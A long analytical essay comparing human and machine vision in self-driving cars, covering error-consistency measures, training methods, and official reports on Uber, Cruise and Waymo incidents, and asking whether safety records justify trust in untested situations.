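In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a way to measure error consistency between people and networks. They reasoned that when two observers are nearly always right, their correct answers say little about how each of them works, so their few errors are the most informative. Their measure is written κ (kappa):

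κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each is. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a driver and a car judge the same road scenes, and each is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 90.25 per cent of the scenes and both wrong on 0.25 per cent, so they would agree on 90.5 per cent. If they agree on 93 per cent, κ is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26.

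The driver and the car agree about 93 per cent of the 1,000 scenes, but they make mostly different mistakes. Each misjudges 50 scenes, and they disagree about 70, so each is wrong alone in 35 and both are wrong in 15. That means they share 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 5 per cent if the errors were unrelated.

A person watching this car would see it misjudge 35 scenes that she would have judged correctly. She would be less likely to notice the 35 scenes where she would have been wrong and the car was right, so the car could seem worse than her even though it is equally accurate. κ also gives all errors the same weight, so mistaking a plastic bag for a rock counts as much as missing a child.

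κ may also be low simply because one observer is less accurate than the other. Suppose the car misjudges every scene that the driver misjudges, plus 150 more, and so is right only 80 per cent of the time. Their agreement is 0.85 and their expected agreement is 0.77, so κ is only 0.35, even though the car makes all of the driver's mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency between people and networks in earlier work.

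Small samples also make κ unreliable, a problem that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses. If the driver and the car judged only 100 scenes, each would make about five errors, and one more or one fewer shared error would change κ by about 0.2.

Networks have become much more accurate on difficult pictures since 2020, but their errors have not become more like ours to the same degree. Burgert and colleagues cite *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) as evidence that even networks that handle distorted pictures well make different errors from people.

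In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 58 recent and older networks. They worried that networks trained on web pictures had already been exposed to ordinary blur and noise, so they invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers parts of it with stickers. In a laboratory, 19 people gave 11,400 answers, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

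The best networks clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and roughly matched people on the other three, although people beat every network on the strongest version of one of these. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted pictures. But κ between people and networks still ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. If two observers were each 95 per cent accurate, a κ of 0.4 would mean that 43 per cent of each one's errors were on pictures the other also got wrong.

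The similarity between machine and human errors also depends on how hard the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted pictures by how much accuracy people lost on them, then compared three families of network. CNNs erred more like people than vision transformers did on mildly distorted pictures. On badly distorted ones, the errors of vision transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture, were more like people's. κ between CNNs and people fell almost to zero on badly blurred or noisy pictures. Networks trained on both images and language erred like people most consistently.

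One person's mistakes in judging pictures were a much better guide to another person's mistakes than to any network's. But on mildly distorted pictures, several networks chose the same wrong label as a person nearly as often as two people did. Someone who tested a car only in light drizzle might therefore be reassured by its familiar errors and have no idea what errors it would make in a downpour.

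### Small changes that people ignore

Networks can also fail on pictures that look normal to us. An "adversarial example" is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network confidently gives the wrong answer. Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) write in *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* that such an image could make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Some methods of making these images work even when the attacker has no access to the inside of the network.

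Training a network on altered images makes it harder to mislead, but Shafiee and colleagues cite work in which new alterations still fooled networks trained this way. Such images are strong evidence that networks use information that people ignore, because an alteration can change a network's answer without changing a person's.

Misleading a network on a computer is easier than misleading a complete car. A car records a sign many times as it approaches, from different distances and angles and in changing light. It may also have the sign's position stored in a map. An alteration that works on one still image may fail under those conditions, so success rates from image tests don't measure the danger to a vehicle. But as Shafiee and colleagues warn, a misreading can still affect how the car drives. A car that relies on cameras alone for a piece of information has less to check it against.

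### What do the differences prove?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that networks are poor models of human vision, because a network can give the same answers as people for quite different reasons. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) treats the faults as fixable with better data and learning methods. Networks also predict activity in the visual parts of the brain better than any other kind of model, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*.

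Firestone's distinction between competence and performance makes some of the differences look less serious. Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But these networks had learned from photographs, so they may have learned a good deal about shape and still failed because everything else about a drawing was unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues made the mixed pictures to get around this problem. They also flashed visual noise after each picture to stop people from processing it further, which made the comparison with simple networks fairer. But a driver usually has longer than 0.3 seconds to look at the road.

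In an example from Funke and colleagues, the choice of pictures seems to have created much of the difference between people and machines. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points, compared with only 14 for machines. Ullman's team concluded that people use features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the pictures by finding the point where people fail. When other researchers chose the crops by finding the point where a machine fails, the machine showed a fairly large drop and people a small one.

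Bowers and Firestone can both be right, because a network may be a poor theory of human vision and some tests may still be unfair to it. For driving, the differences between human and machine vision are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a network might rely on texture, engineers can check whether it still detects vehicles with unusual paintwork, using the same cameras and software as the car. Either result would be evidence about the car's safety, whether or not its network works like human vision.

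### Training a network to see more like a person

Making a network more human could still be worthwhile if it made the network fail less often. Geirhos and colleagues tried this by repainting the photographs in a large training set in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, up from 22, and coped better with almost every distortion they tried except blur. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76 to 60 per cent.

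They also tested whether the repainted pictures helped a network find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them, which is closer to what a car's perception module does. The score on a standard test rose from 70.7 to 75.1 for a network trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures and then further on the ordinary ones. The network trained only on repainted pictures, the one that relied so heavily on shape, scored 70.6. The improvement therefore came from the mixture of pictures, not from greater reliance on shape alone.

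In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight when training a neural network. A newborn sees a blurred, nearly colourless world and can't make out faint contrasts. The researchers collected measurements of how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast improve up to the age of 25, and adjusted the training pictures to match, so the network began with an infant's view and ended with an adult's.

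A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way chose shape 34 per cent of the time. With the strongest version of the new training, it reached 90 per cent, which is within the human range, but lost some accuracy. With a milder version, it reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65 per cent against 63.

An intermediate version, which lost about 4 points of accuracy, had much larger gains on damaged pictures. With severe noise, blur or simulated weather such as rain and snow, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. On one type of deliberately altered image, its accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent. The gains on rain and snow are more interesting than the gain on blur, because its training included blur but not rain or snow.

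Lu and colleagues also tested whether the human order mattered, by giving another network the same range of adjustments in random order. That network relied on shape less than the one trained in the human order. But most of the effect came from contrast. Training with only the development of contrast gave a shape score of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three adjustments together. Copying only a useful part of human development may therefore be enough.

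It is harder to show that relying on shape made the network more robust. Burgert and colleagues cite research in which training on repainted pictures improved robustness even without greater reliance on shape. They also cite a study in which neither shape nor texture preference reliably predicted how well networks handled new kinds of picture. Kim and colleagues found that the old test linked accuracy to a preference for texture among networks of the same design, but to a preference for shape across different designs. When they used clearer pictures, the more accurate networks generally made better use of both shape and texture.

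Captions may also make networks see more like people. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), small networks trained with help from language relied less on texture and more on shape than ordinary ones. This fits CLIP's similarity to people in the tile experiment and Xu and colleagues' results for networks trained on images and language.

Language may work by changing which things a network treats as similar. To a person, a bicycle is more like a scooter than a metal gate, though the bicycle and gate are both made of thin bars. Researchers call agreement between people and networks on such similarities representation alignment. According to Burgert and colleagues, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in 2023 that this alignment depends more on what a network learns from than on its size.

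Engineers can also take the simpler option of training the network on the conditions they are worried about. Li and colleagues took a large network that recognised 45 per cent of the mosaic pictures and trained it on other pictures with the same six distortions. It then recognised 81 per cent. They think it probably relied on features that people don't use. Shafiee and colleagues describe a similar method for driving, in which researchers add artificial fog to clear street scenes because only about 0.01 per cent of driving in North America takes place in thick fog. Networks trained on these scenes coped better with fog.

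This is the strongest alternative to human-like training, and it works well for problems that engineers can identify in advance. Human-like training would be more valuable if it also helped with problems nobody had thought of. Lu's results with rain and snow suggest that it might, but they come from photographs of single objects. A driving network has to find a pedestrian among parked cars, judge her distance and track her as she moves, and those tests measured none of these abilities.

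### Does human attention help a car to drive?

The most direct attempts to make driving software more human use records of where drivers look, as Xia and colleagues did. This is sensible because an experienced driver looks at what she thinks is relevant. A network trained only on how she controls the car might learn that she slowed down, but not that she was looking at a child between two vans.

*FocusDrive* (2026) combines gaze with language. The model describes an object, marks its place in the image, and then uses that part of the image to help decide how to drive. It might pick out a cyclist at the kerb before deciding to give her more room. The model is trained both to predict a map of where drivers looked and to plan a path from sensor data and a navigation command.

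These tasks measure different abilities, so a network can predict gaze accurately and still plan badly, or plan well while attending to things that drivers ignore. The planning part of *FocusDrive* also relies only partly on human judgment. Software screens the driving scenes for risk to decide what the model should focus on, and people then review the results. The last stage of training rewards the model for its driving score, which can lead it to depart from human habits where they don't help.

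Other projects follow a similar idea. *AEGIS* (2025) uses human attention to guide vehicle systems and help explain what they do. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses neuro-cognitive measures in the rewards that train a vehicle's controller.

A better driving score wouldn't prove that human gaze was the cause, because any hint about where to look might help a network learn faster. A convincing test would train the same network three times, once with real gaze, once with gaze records shuffled between scenes, and once with important regions chosen by software alone. It would then compare collisions, preferably on roads or in conditions missing from the training data. If the network trained on real gaze had the fewest collisions, the benefit would come from something drivers know. Lu and colleagues' random-order experiment was a similar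 control for visual development.

Training a network on human gaze also has limits. People can look straight at a motorcycle and fail to notice it, so gaze records don't reliably show what they perceived. People also have to choose where to look, while a car with cameras on every side does not. A network that copied those choices too closely could learn to ignore a side street that its cameras had recorded clearly.

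Some evidence suggests that networks can improve by becoming less like us, or at least without becoming more like us. Li and colleagues say that higher scores on their test now indicate vision that is better than human and less human-like. Their κ values support the weaker claim that networks have improved without becoming more human-like, because the range is about the same as it was for older networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that networks trained on richer sets of data matched monkeys' brains less well. But greater accuracy does not always come with less likeness to people. Vision transformers were often more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures and less like people on mildly distorted ones, while the networks trained with language did well on both kinds of distorted picture.

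Waymo is replacing many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, because this "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". Human priors are assumptions that engineers build in, such as which parts of a scene deserve attention. Waymo's low crash rate shows that a car designed with this approach can drive safely, but not how much the approach contributes or whether the same car would do better if it were also trained on human gaze.

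Even Waymo uses a more human-like network for some problems. A model trained on images and language helps its cars interpret the gestures of a police officer directing traffic at a collision, for example. Xu and colleagues found that networks of this broad type make the most human-like errors on photographs. Waymo finds them too slow to control the car in real time and too weak at judging space, so it uses them for advice and leaves the immediate driving to faster software that combines camera, lidar and radar data.

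## Does a good record justify trust in situations it does not cover?

Waymo's crash record covers only the streets where the company's cars drove and the weather and emergencies they met there. We can conclude from it that the cars will also cope with a flood or a citywide power outage only if we assume that those situations resemble the ones in the record.

Medical trials have the same limit, since their results apply to patients like those who took part. If all of them were adults, doctors would want some further reason before giving the drug to newborns. The same caution applies when a neurosurgeon, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, compares driverless cars to a treatment so successful that researchers stop the trial early and offer it to everyone.

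### The argument from new situations

The process view is strongest here. Its supporters can accept the whole crash record and still ask why the results should hold in situations it doesn't cover. Networks may rely on features that people ignore, so a street that looks ordinary to a passenger could be unlike anything in the network's training. This makes it hard for a person to tell which situations the record covers.

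We can judge a human driver by more than her record. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps half an hour and never finds out what she would do if a horse bolted into the road. He assumes she would brake, because she sees and understands horses much as he does. Her licence therefore depends on a very short record and a great deal of background knowledge about people. If a car perceived the road as people do, we could make the same assumption about it and expect it to notice what a driver would notice, even in a scene nobody had tested.

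The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light but not wishful thinking. On this view, called process reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing what she sees without knowing how her eyes work. This seems to favour the view that self-driving cars need only drive as safely as people, since a car's perception could be reliable without resembling a person's.

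In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed an objection that they called the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate. When a car detects a woman pushing a bicycle at dusk, we could describe the process as using its perception software, using that software at dusk, or using it on someone pushing a bicycle. We have to choose one description before calling the process reliable, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose. Crash records have the same problem. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes describes its driving in general, so it may not be a good guide for a passenger whose taxi is approaching a burning building.

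Human-like perception would give us one way to judge a car in situations its record does not cover. If the car's perception worked like human vision, we could consult a century of experience with how well people see at dusk or near a fire.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed "computational reliabilism", an account of when to trust computer simulations that are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that scientists can be justified in trusting the results if they have good evidence that the method is reliable. That evidence may include tests against known answers, checks that small changes don't change the result much, expert knowledge, and the method's past successes and failures. On this account, a track record is only part of the evidence, but the rest doesn't require the machine to resemble a person.

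### A rare weakness in a good average

A made-up car shows how much an average can hide. Suppose its crash risk on ordinary miles is 0.18 times that of human drivers, about the level of Waymo's injury record, but in certain unusual situations it is 100 times the human level. If those situations make up a share p of its miles, its average risk R, compared with a human risk of 1, is:

R = 0.18(1 − p) + 100p

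If one mile in 10,000 is unusual, R is about 0.19, so the weakness hardly affects the average. If one mile in 100 is unusual, R is about 1.18, and the car is more dangerous than a human driver. The two are equally dangerous at about one unusual mile in 122.

It would take a long time to detect the problem from crash totals. If one mile in 10,000 were unusual, a fleet of these cars would have about 194 injury crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, based on Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. About 10 of those would happen in the unusual situations. A fleet without this weakness would have about 184, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 14 either way, so nobody could detect the difference from the total. Investigators who read every crash report might spot the pattern.

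The share of unusual miles can also rise without any change to the car, for example if a company begins service in a snowy city or a disaster strikes a city where it already operates. The factor of 100 is invented, so the example shows only that a car with a good record can still have a serious weakness. Official reports on five real failures give a better idea of what such weaknesses are like and whether human-like perception would have removed them.

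### Two pedestrians

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, whose sensors included lidar, radar and eleven cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

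Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. Even with Uber's limits on its braking, the car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, alternating between vehicle and unknown object, and later switching to bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore did not recognise that she was crossing the road, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

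Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when that second began. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision, and the car was still doing 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Volvo's own emergency braking could not step in because Uber had switched it off.

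The sensors worked in this crash, but recognition, prediction and the braking rules all failed. The crash is good evidence for the process view, because people don't lose track of an object when they change their minds about what it is. A driver who first mistook the shape for a cart would still have seen it moving across the road. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the operator's human perception didn't help, because she was looking at her phone. NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators.

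Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised system would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the car needed one feature of human perception, the ability to track an object without being sure what it is, and engineers could add it without making the rest of the system more humanlike.

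Cruise's crash on 2 October 2023 also began with a pedestrian in an unexpected place. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineers. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane.

The taxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, in full view of the taxi's cameras. The taxi kept going at almost 18 mph and then sped up slightly. A driver who took the average 1.3 seconds to react to the first impact would have had 1.6 seconds left, enough to stop from that speed by braking hard.

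The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, because the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was programmed to clear the lane after one. The taxi's body hid much of her from the lidar. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The engineers acknowledge in their report that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

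The taxi failed first at prediction and then at recognition, and then it followed a rule that made it move before anyone had established where the woman was. If it had perceived the scene as an attentive driver does, it might have avoided the first impact and would very probably not have dragged her. Staying still after the collision, a much cruder measure, would also have prevented the dragging. According to NHTSA, Cruise said after the recall that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves.

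Cruise's managers also made serious mistakes. The company's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise said one reason was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. These omissions are a problem for the outcome view as well, because much of the crash record comes from reports that companies write about their own cars.

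### Failures without a crash

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district listed 19 cases, including one in which a car passed moments after a student had crossed in front, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars stopped for the buses, or began to stop, then set off again too soon. They had an older rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. In August 2025 a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way. The filing supports Missy Cummings's earlier suspicion that an update was at fault.

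Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which comes to roughly 14 million miles between the wide release of the software in mid-September and the start of the repair in early November. The injury statistics for those miles would not have revealed the problem. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, could still tell The Robot Report that human drivers had twelve times as many injury crashes with pedestrians.

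In these cases the cars seem to have sensed and recognised the buses well enough, but their predictions failed and their rules had the wrong priorities. Perceiving the buses more accurately, or more as people do, would not have helped. The software needed either something more like a driver's knowledge of why school buses stop or a rule that gave the stop arm priority. Waymo's repair added such a rule.

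The school district reported another violation on 1 December, after the repair, according to CBT News. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus, in daylight and clear weather.

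Waymo's next public failure came from too much caution. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, a precaution Waymo had introduced in its early days of service. At about 5 pm the requests began to overwhelm the staff, and some cars sat waiting at junctions.

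Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid robotaxi rides, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. They drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, some of which had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

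The effects on emergency services were more serious than one would expect from the number of stops. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many others. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

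If Waymo's account is right, its cars usually recognised the dark signals. The delays occurred because a rule made the cars wait for confirmation and Waymo had not provided enough people to answer. The company had already had a warning in June 2025, when city dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

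A human driver in San Francisco would have had an advantage, though more in reasoning than in sight. After two or three dark traffic signals, she would have realised that the power was out and expected the next one to be dark too. Waymo's cars now get that information from headquarters, which marks the area of a blackout so that they need fewer confirmations there.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The Dallas Observer (2026) describes a video from around the time of a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, in which a Waymo blocks an ambulance near the scene. NHTSA gave no rates, so we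 can't tell from its letter whether driverless cars obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do.

Human-like understanding might help most in these cases. A driver who sees smoke and a hose across the street will stay out, even if she has never seen a fire scene like it. It isn't clear from the letter, though, how many cars failed to detect a flare and how many detected it but had no suitable rule. In some cases the companies failed too. During the San Francisco blackout, the city messaged the companies to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo that was blocking the street.

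### Would human likeness have been enough?

All five situations were foreseeable. People jaywalk, school buses stop every weekday, and cities lose power. NHTSA wrote in its letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Even the Cruise crash combined two familiar events, a driver hitting a pedestrian and the pedestrian landing in the next lane. Cruise staff nonetheless used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether a car could have tracked her. Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. These cases therefore support thorough testing more than they support the process view, whose main argument concerns situations that nobody could have listed.

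People also fail in unusual situations. The Nissan driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in front of him, and braked only afterwards. The made-up calculation left out such failures by keeping human risk at 1 everywhere. If people became 19 times as likely to crash on the one mile in 100 that was unusual, their average would rise to about 1.18, the same as the car's. To know whether a new situation makes a robotaxi the worse choice, we need to know how people would do in it, and often nobody has measured that.

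The comparison also has to hold the car to the same human standard throughout. Koopman criticises the engineers' report on Cruise for switching standards. In one place the report excuses the car because a reasonable person could not have reacted in time, but elsewhere it treats the car as an immature robot that could not be expected to understand what its own camera recorded.

A more basic difficulty is that evidence of human likeness also comes from a limited sample. Researchers can show that a network makes human-like errors on the pictures they test, but they have to assume that it would do the same on others, and Xu and colleagues' results with badly distorted pictures give reason to doubt this. The examiner's assumption about the horse is safer because he and the learner have the same kind of eyes and brain and grew up among the same kinds of things. The process view can support predictions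 about new situations only if the car arrives at its answers in a similar way to people, which is much harder to establish than that it gives similar answers.

Supporters of the outcome view can respond to the school bus and blackout cases by proposing that safety records cover more than crashes. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA notes that crash statistics miss blocked ambulances and passed school buses, but a safety record could include both. Cities could count illegal bus passings per million miles, or the minutes by which each fleet delays emergency vehicles. They would need the same figures for human drivers, as well as the companies' cooperation. SFMTA says Waymo's confidentiality claims keep the city from learning where the company's cars stalled and for how long. Broader measures would have exposed the school bus fault well before a child was hurt, but they still can't show how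 the cars would perform in an earthquake that hasn't happened.

The same article proposes testing whether a car can recognise that a situation is beyond it and then take a safe default action. The right default depends on the situation. Cruise's taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, while some of Waymo's cars stayed where they were during the blackout when they should have moved. Engineers call the fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. To choose well, a car needs some understanding of what is happening around it. This is a point in favour of the process view, though it concerns understanding more than vision.

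### One flaw in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. When one misjudges a dark junction, the driver behind may well judge it correctly. But cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way on the same evening.

Suppose each of 800 robotaxis stalls on one day in 100. If they stall independently, about 8 will need help on a typical day, and more than 20 will need help on fewer than one day in 10,000. If a shared fault always stalls them all at once, all 800 will need help on one day in 100 and none will on the other days. Both fleets average 8 stalls a day, so they would have the same record over time. But a company with enough staff to rescue 20 cars a day would cope easily in the first case and leave the city blocked in the second.

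San Francisco's blackout was partly like the second case. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He thinks this is difficult for a company that treats each car independently rather than as part of a larger system. He also wondered whether the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In an earthquake, cars that wait for a person to answer might get no reply. Senator Edward Markey's investigation (2026) found that standards and qualifications for the companies' remote staff vary widely.

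Shared failures also make a long record less informative than its mileage suggests. Waymo's 271 million miles include many junctions but very few large blackouts, and the company says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller ones. If a weakness appears only during a citywide disruption, 829 cars in the same blackout are closer to a single test than to 829 independent tests.

Making the cars' perception more human would not stop them from all making the same mistakes, because identical copies of a human-like network would still share its flaws. People share some blind spots too, such as a tendency to overlook motorcycles. But drivers differ in experience and attention, and when one freezes, most of the others keep moving. Several companies with different software would give a city some of the same variety, as long as their cars didn't all depend on the same mobile network.

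SFMTA argues that the risk grows with the size of the fleet. It wants California to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no issue that needed new rules. Waymo had already set up alerts for surges in requests about dark traffic signals.

Identical software does make repairs much faster. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November to fix the school bus fault, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days. But the update began more than six weeks after the first known case on 22 September, and Waymo was lucky that no child was hit in that time. A fault that first appeared during an earthquake would affect every car in the city before engineers could start fixing it.

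## Do passengers and other road users need a car that perceives as they do?

People in traffic constantly guess what others have noticed. A woman waiting to cross sees a driver glance at her and slow down, and concludes that he has seen her. She can infer this because she knows roughly what she would have noticed in his seat. A guess made this way about a driverless car may be wrong even when the car is working as its engineers intended.

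### Guessing what the car has noticed

Sometimes the car detects something that the people around it haven't. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h with another driver one second, or 13.9 metres, behind. Its roof sensor detects a child over the top of a parked car, hidden from the driver behind, and the taxi brakes hard. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the outcome depends on how soon the second driver reacts. At the test-track reaction times given earlier, a driver who had also seen the child (0.72 seconds) would travel 10 metres before braking, but a surprised driver (1.10 seconds) would travel 15.3 metres and hit the taxi.

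Human drivers don't seem to rear-end Waymo's cars more often than they rear-end each other's, so the danger looks manageable. A car that detects the child early can also slow down gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react.

The opposite problem arises when a car misses something any driver would notice. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one clip, in which a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The parents wave the car on as it slows, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family begins to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

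The parents had good reason to think it was safe to cross, because a driver who sits still for 11 seconds after such a wave is insisting that the family go first. Brown says the scene is similar to the main problem his team found. But people tend to upload interesting clips, so the footage can't show how often cars do this, and the software has changed a lot since 2023.

Brown has also filmed self-driving cars in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes their difficulty at four-way junctions, where drivers have to work out who arrived first. The self-driving car stops and waits a very long time before moving. Sometimes another car moves at the same time, so the self-driving car stops again, and the other driver can't tell whether it is going. *Walking with Robots* (2026) similarly notes that when a self-driving car halts, people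 are unsure whether it is giving way to someone.

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for an uncertain machine. But Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project as Brown, says human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other people interpret a stop as they would any other movement, and act on it.

### Is predictable behaviour enough?

In these examples, a self-driving car needs to resemble a human driver mainly in its visible behaviour. Pedestrians decide whether to cross using traffic lights, crosswalks and cues such as whether a car is braking, how far away it is and how soon it will arrive, according to *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026). None of these cues depends on how the car perceives. A pedestrian can plan around a car that slows early and steadily, whether it detected her with a camera or a lidar.

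The same is true of many cues that a car needs to pick up from people. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that drivers make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests, much of this by edging forward or slowing slightly at the right moment. Lidar and radar can measure such movements precisely. The car still has to learn what they mean, but it can do so without seeing as people do.

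A car can even respond sensibly to something it doesn't recognise. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that if all the human drivers nearby are doing the same thing, the car should probably do it too. When everyone pulls over for an approaching ambulance, the car pulls over as well, even if its software cannot recognise an ambulance. People in their user study were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make.

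Some of those mistakes could be serious. In the Austin school bus case of January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a car that copied them would have broken the law too. Copying is also impossible when there are no human drivers nearby, which may happen on a street full of robotaxis.

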